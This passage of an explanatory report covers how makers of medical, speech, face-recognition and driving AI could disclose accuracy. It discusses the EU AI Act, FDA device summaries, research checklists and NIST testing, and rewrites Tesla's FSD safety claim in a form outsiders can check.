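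If a company discloses its exclusions, a reader can work out the best and worst cases. Suppose software catches a share s of the disease in images it accepts, and a share x of ill patients have images it rejects. The share of all ill patients whose disease somebody catches then lies between two limits:

lowest: s × (1 − x)

highest: s × (1 − x) + x

The lowest figure assumes that nobody follows up the rejected images, and the highest assumes that staff find all the disease in them. If s is 95% and x is 16%, the range is 80% to 96%. If the company doesn't disclose x, readers have only the 95% figure and can't calculate the range.

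A company would have to describe its human baseline as fully as its product. For transcription, it would have to say whether the people knew about the test, how much context they heard, and whether the figure is for the average transcriber or the best one. For driving, it would have to define a crash and state the places, the types of road and the age of the cars.

### The European Union's accuracy declaration

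The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these disclosures compulsory for "high-risk" systems. *Article 15* requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to declare the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and describe the training and test data.

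These rules would deal with several of the earlier problems. A company that knew its retinal software struggled with dim photographs would have to tell the clinic. But neither article requires the company to report a human baseline, raw counts or a confidence interval, or to say who ran the test. The phrase "when appropriate" also lets the company argue that it doesn't need to publish results by subgroup.

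The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including most software that reads medical scans, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the date for its category is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some requirements where another safety law gives equal protection.

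Most of the other products in the earlier cases are not subject to these duties. Ordinary dictation software and legal research tools for law firms are not normally high-risk under the Act. Cars have their own approval rules, which the Act affects only indirectly, so Articles 13 and 15 would not have required Tesla to explain its "seven times safer" claim.

Companies also lack an agreed method for measuring accuracy. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not set any. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Until they finish, two companies could declare the same accuracy after tests of very different difficulty.

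The public will be able to read only some of the declarations. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires companies to put their instructions in an EU database, so a job applicant could look up the declared accuracy of a hiring tool. It exempts systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, which the Commission's *Article 49* places in a secure, non-public section. A suspect therefore could not look up the declared accuracy of a police face-recognition system. The registration duty applies to the list of sensitive uses and does not cover medical devices.

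### Public summaries of US medical devices

US companies that want to sell medical AI usually have to send test results to the FDA, which publishes a summary. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's public list of authorised products, the summaries leave out most of the information that companies may submit.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of all AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. About 47% omitted the study design, 53% the sample size and 82% the number of sites. Fewer than 5% described the patients' demographics.

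Subgroup results are also rare. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 56% of them had a clinical performance study. For nearly a quarter, the company said it had done no such study, and for almost 20% the documents did not make this clear. Of the studies done, 29% gave results by sex and 23% by age, so only about one device in six had published results for men and women separately.

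A company may have run tests that the summary doesn't mention. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, have both worked on FDA-cleared devices and published a study of the FDA's requirements in 2025. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that, in Diab and Lotter's experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites that were not used in training. They suspect that nearly all AI products for measuring features in scans were tested on real patients' data, even where the summary doesn't say so.

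Lotter also told Carey that companies disclose less when they modify a device and apply for clearance again. A hospital buying the fourth version of a product may therefore find less evidence about it than about the first. Diab and Lotter want a required checklist for the summaries and a third-party database of test results. They also want companies to run prospective studies, which follow new patients, for any software that reads scans without a radiologist.

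The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that public summaries give the size and source of the training and test data, the patients' demographics, and how the company kept the two datasets separate. It also recommends that companies describe statistical uncertainty and their plans for updates. The guidance was still a non-binding draft in July 2026, and the FDA has put the final version on its B-list, which is for guidance it will finish if resources permit.

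More complete summaries would still not show whether patients benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviewed every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The review relied partly on automated searches and on trial links in FDA summaries, so it may have missed some trials, but probably too few to change its conclusion.

A summary also applies only to the use that the FDA cleared. If a company's product is cleared to sort urgent scans but the company advertises it as a way to diagnose disease, the accuracy figure in the summary doesn't measure how well it diagnoses. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, examines discrepancies between cleared uses and companies' marketing.

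### Research guidelines and crash reports

Medical researchers have stricter rules for their papers. STARD-AI, which Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, covers studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist that already included the counts behind each accuracy figure, confidence intervals, missing data and funding. The new items concern the datasets, the AI product and its fairness to different groups.

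CONSORT-AI, from 2020, does the same for randomised trials. Researchers should name the software version, explain how they handled unusable images, analyse the product's errors and say whether others can access the software. A trial's control group provides the human baseline, which is what staff achieved without the product.

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist has 15 recommendations for comparing driverless cars' crashes with human drivers' crashes. Its authors include staff from Waymo and Swiss Re, and two of the insurance institute researchers who later counted Waymo's crashes. The recommendations are to use comparable data, be open about methods and interpret results carefully. Tesla's comparison of its airbag crashes with the country's tow-away crashes would fail on comparability.

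All three are guidelines for researchers. A journal can require a checklist before it publishes a paper, but a company can advertise the same figure without one.

US crash reports have the opposite problem, since companies must file them but don't have to include mileage. NHTSA gives this as a reason not to use the reports to rank companies. It also points out that some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others learn of crashes only from customers or the police. A simple count would therefore penalise the companies with the best monitoring.

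Compulsory mileage reports would solve only the first problem. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for driverless vehicles in which members would report their mileage regularly. Companies with poor records could stay out, and the programme would not cover FSD in customers' cars, because a driver has to supervise it. A more useful rule would require every company that files crash reports to give its monthly mileage by software version, type of road and area. Without the area, nobody could adjust for the large differences between cities.

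| Instrument | Who must follow it | Main disclosures | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Purpose, accuracy, metrics and conditions; sometimes groups and test data | Human baseline, counts, confidence intervals |
| FDA draft on public summaries | Nobody yet | Data sources, patient demographics, separation of training and test data, uncertainty | Human baseline, funding, a way to repeat the test |
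| STARD-AI and CONSORT-AI | Researchers, if a journal insists | Counts, confidence intervals, exclusions, funding | Claims outside research papers |
| RAVE | Nobody | Comparable crash data, methods, limits of the result | Claims outside research papers |
| US crash reports | Makers and operators of the vehicles | Individual crashes | Mileage |

### Publication, secret tests and confidential inspection

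Outsiders can check a claim with the least effort when the company publishes its evidence. For example, a critic can use the data that Waymo posts to try a different definition of a crash. The mileage is the weak point because only Waymo can count it. An auditor could check it by comparing the odometers of a random sample of cars with the company's records, without seeing any software.

An outside body can also run a test that no company has seen. NIST, the US standards institute, has done this for face recognition for many years, and since 2017 developers have been able to submit software for free at any time of year. NIST runs the finished programs on its own computers, using government photographs that the developers can't see, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

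Face-recognition software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). NIST sets each program's cut-off so that all of them have the same rate of false matches, such as one in a million, and then compares their rates of false non-matches. A developer therefore can't improve its ranking by choosing a flattering cut-off. The chest X-ray comparison in Sheffield had no such control, because each product came with its maker's own setting.

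NIST's tests can also show differences in error rates between groups that a company might not publish. In 2019 it reported results for 189 programs from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many of the programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some showed much smaller differences. The FTC later used NIST's results in its case against IntelliVision, so it didn't have to design its own test.

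A developer can exploit even a secret test by submitting many versions and advertising the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true error rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 10,000 items, each version would make about 100 errors, give or take ten, and the luckiest would typically make about 85, so the company could advertise an error rate of 0.85%. On a test of a million items, the luckiest version would typically have a measured error rate of about 0.985%. NIST limits this effect by using very large collections and making developers wait a few months between submissions.

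NIST's tests have other limits. A developer may submit a research prototype instead of the product it sells, and a visa photograph is usually clearer than a picture from a shop's security camera. Outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to trust NIST. Participation is also voluntary, and in the retinal comparisons most of the invited companies did not take part.

A secret test works best when every product can receive the same input and somebody knows the right answer. It would suit speech recognition and scan-reading software, and the retinal comparisons in the United States and London already worked in much the same way. The FDA (2026) has asked for comments on testing medical devices built on generative AI with benchmarks, then confirming the results in clinics. A secret test can't measure a car's crash rate, because serious crashes are too rare to reproduce on a test track.

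The third arrangement is confidential inspection, which lets a regulator see far more than the public can. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks for enough technical detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model, and no company would want to publish that much detail. It also asks how many clinicians set the reference standard, what qualifications they had and how often they disagreed.

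However, confidential inspection works only if the regulator analyzes the data correctly. NHTSA had Tesla's data when it announced the 40% fall in crashes, but outsiders found the errors in its analysis only after suing for the spreadsheet. A regulator that endorses a company's figure should publish the counts used to calculate it.

For most products with a fixed input, a secret test is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on the company's honesty or choice of data. For cars, published counts with audited mileage are more practical. Confidential inspection is a useful addition to both methods when companies have good reason to protect the material, but it is a poor substitute for either.

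### Objections to disclosure

Few of the ten disclosures reveal how a product works, though companies often argue that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. That objection is fair for a model's design or the suppliers of its training data. Several of Tesla's rivals already publish their mileage or leave their crash descriptions readable, so they evidently don't need to keep this information secret. A competitor could use mileage by street to see where a robotaxi company is expanding, but the company could avoid that by publishing totals for larger areas a few months late.

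The FDA's draft would let companies leave out patient identifiers, trade secrets and "confidential commercial information". An exemption this broad could weaken the rule, because a company might argue that an unflattering result for older patients is commercially sensitive. The FDA could prevent this by stating that test results never qualify for the exemption.

Patient privacy is a better reason for withholding individual records, but it seldom justifies withholding totals, except for small groups. If a table showed one cancer in a woman over 90 at a named hospital, local people might recognise her. Hospitals can merge small groups or leave them out of the public version. They can also keep the images on site and have the software run there, as in the comparison on US veterans' photographs.

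Companies can tune their products to a published test, as several makers of speech recognisers apparently did. To limit this, a company can publish its scoring rules and a sample of the questions while an outside body keeps the rest secret. It can also release a full set of questions after replacing it, so that outsiders can check the old scores.

Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. The number of cases needed to measure a sensitivity p to within a margin d is roughly:

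n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 people with the disease. If 1.4% of patients have it, as in Sheffield, the company needs nearly 10,000 consecutive X-rays. Narrowing the margin to two points raises this to more than 60,000. A small firm may not be able to afford a study that large, but it can publish the smaller one with its wider interval and make a more modest claim. Public money can also help, as it did with the retinal comparisons.

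The European Union's 2026 amendments extend several concessions for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, whose maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. Lower fines make mistakes less expensive, but companies still have to pay for testing. Once a company has run a test, most of the ten disclosures cost little.

Companies that disclose more may also look worse than those that disclose less. If a company publishes results for ten groups, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one group will look significantly worse by luck alone, even if the product works equally well for all of them. A rival that publishes only an average avoids this risk. Similarly, journalists can report on the crashes in Waymo's detailed data, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that withholds its mileage.

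Few buyers know which figures to look for, so they may not notice when one is missing. If they did notice and assumed the worst, in theory the company with the best result would publish it, the next best would follow, and soon only the worst would stay silent. A compulsory checklist like the one Diab and Lotter propose would help, because every company would fill in the same form and buyers could see any blank space.

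Disclosure may also benefit companies commercially. The FDA's draft guidance cites evidence that suitable information about a device can more than double people's willingness to use it. That may not persuade a company with a poor product, so disclosure needs to be compulsory for the most important claims.

### "Seven times safer" as a checkable claim

Outsiders could check the following version of Tesla's claim that FSD is seven times safer. The letters stand for figures Tesla would have to supply.

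> From 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, Teslas in the United States running FSD (Supervised) versions [V] to [W], with a driver supervising, covered [A] million miles off controlled-access highways. They had [B] crashes in which an airbag deployed. A crash counts if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Over the same period, Teslas of the same model years, with a person driving and active safety features on, covered [C] million miles on the same types of road and had [D] such crashes. Their crash rate was [R] times the rate with FSD (95% confidence interval [L] to [U]). These figures leave out [E] crashes for which the cars sent no usable data. Drivers chose when to use FSD, and we have not adjusted for weather, time of day or differences between drivers. Tesla collected the data and paid for the analysis. An outside auditor checked the mileage. We publish the miles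 and crashes by month, state, road type and software version on our website.

The statement covers nine of the ten disclosures. It omits overlap with training data, which matters less for a count of real crashes than for a test with known answers. A second paragraph in the same form would cover highways.

Anyone could then check the arithmetic:

R = (D / C) / (B / A)

95% confidence interval: R divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × √(1/B + 1/D))

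Tesla's July 2026 figures, which cover all types of road, were one major collision every 5.5 million miles with FSD and one every 2.2 million miles without it. If the cars drove 3 billion miles with FSD and 6.6 billion without it, that would mean about 545 major collisions with FSD and 3,000 without. R, the collision rate without FSD divided by the rate with it, would be 2.5, with an interval of 2.3 to 2.7, so chance would be a minor concern.

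The missing crashes could affect R more than chance does. If E were 100 and every one of those crashes had happened with FSD on, R would fall to 2.1. A reader could also match the B crashes to the reports Tesla files with NHTSA, since both would use the same 30-second rule. Miles by state and road type would let researchers compare crash rates within the same state and type of road and see whether the advantage shrank.

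The full statement is too long for an advertisement, but a short one can link to it. If the ratio were still 2.5 under the stricter counting rules, Tesla could advertise "60% fewer airbag crashes per mile than Teslas driven without FSD".
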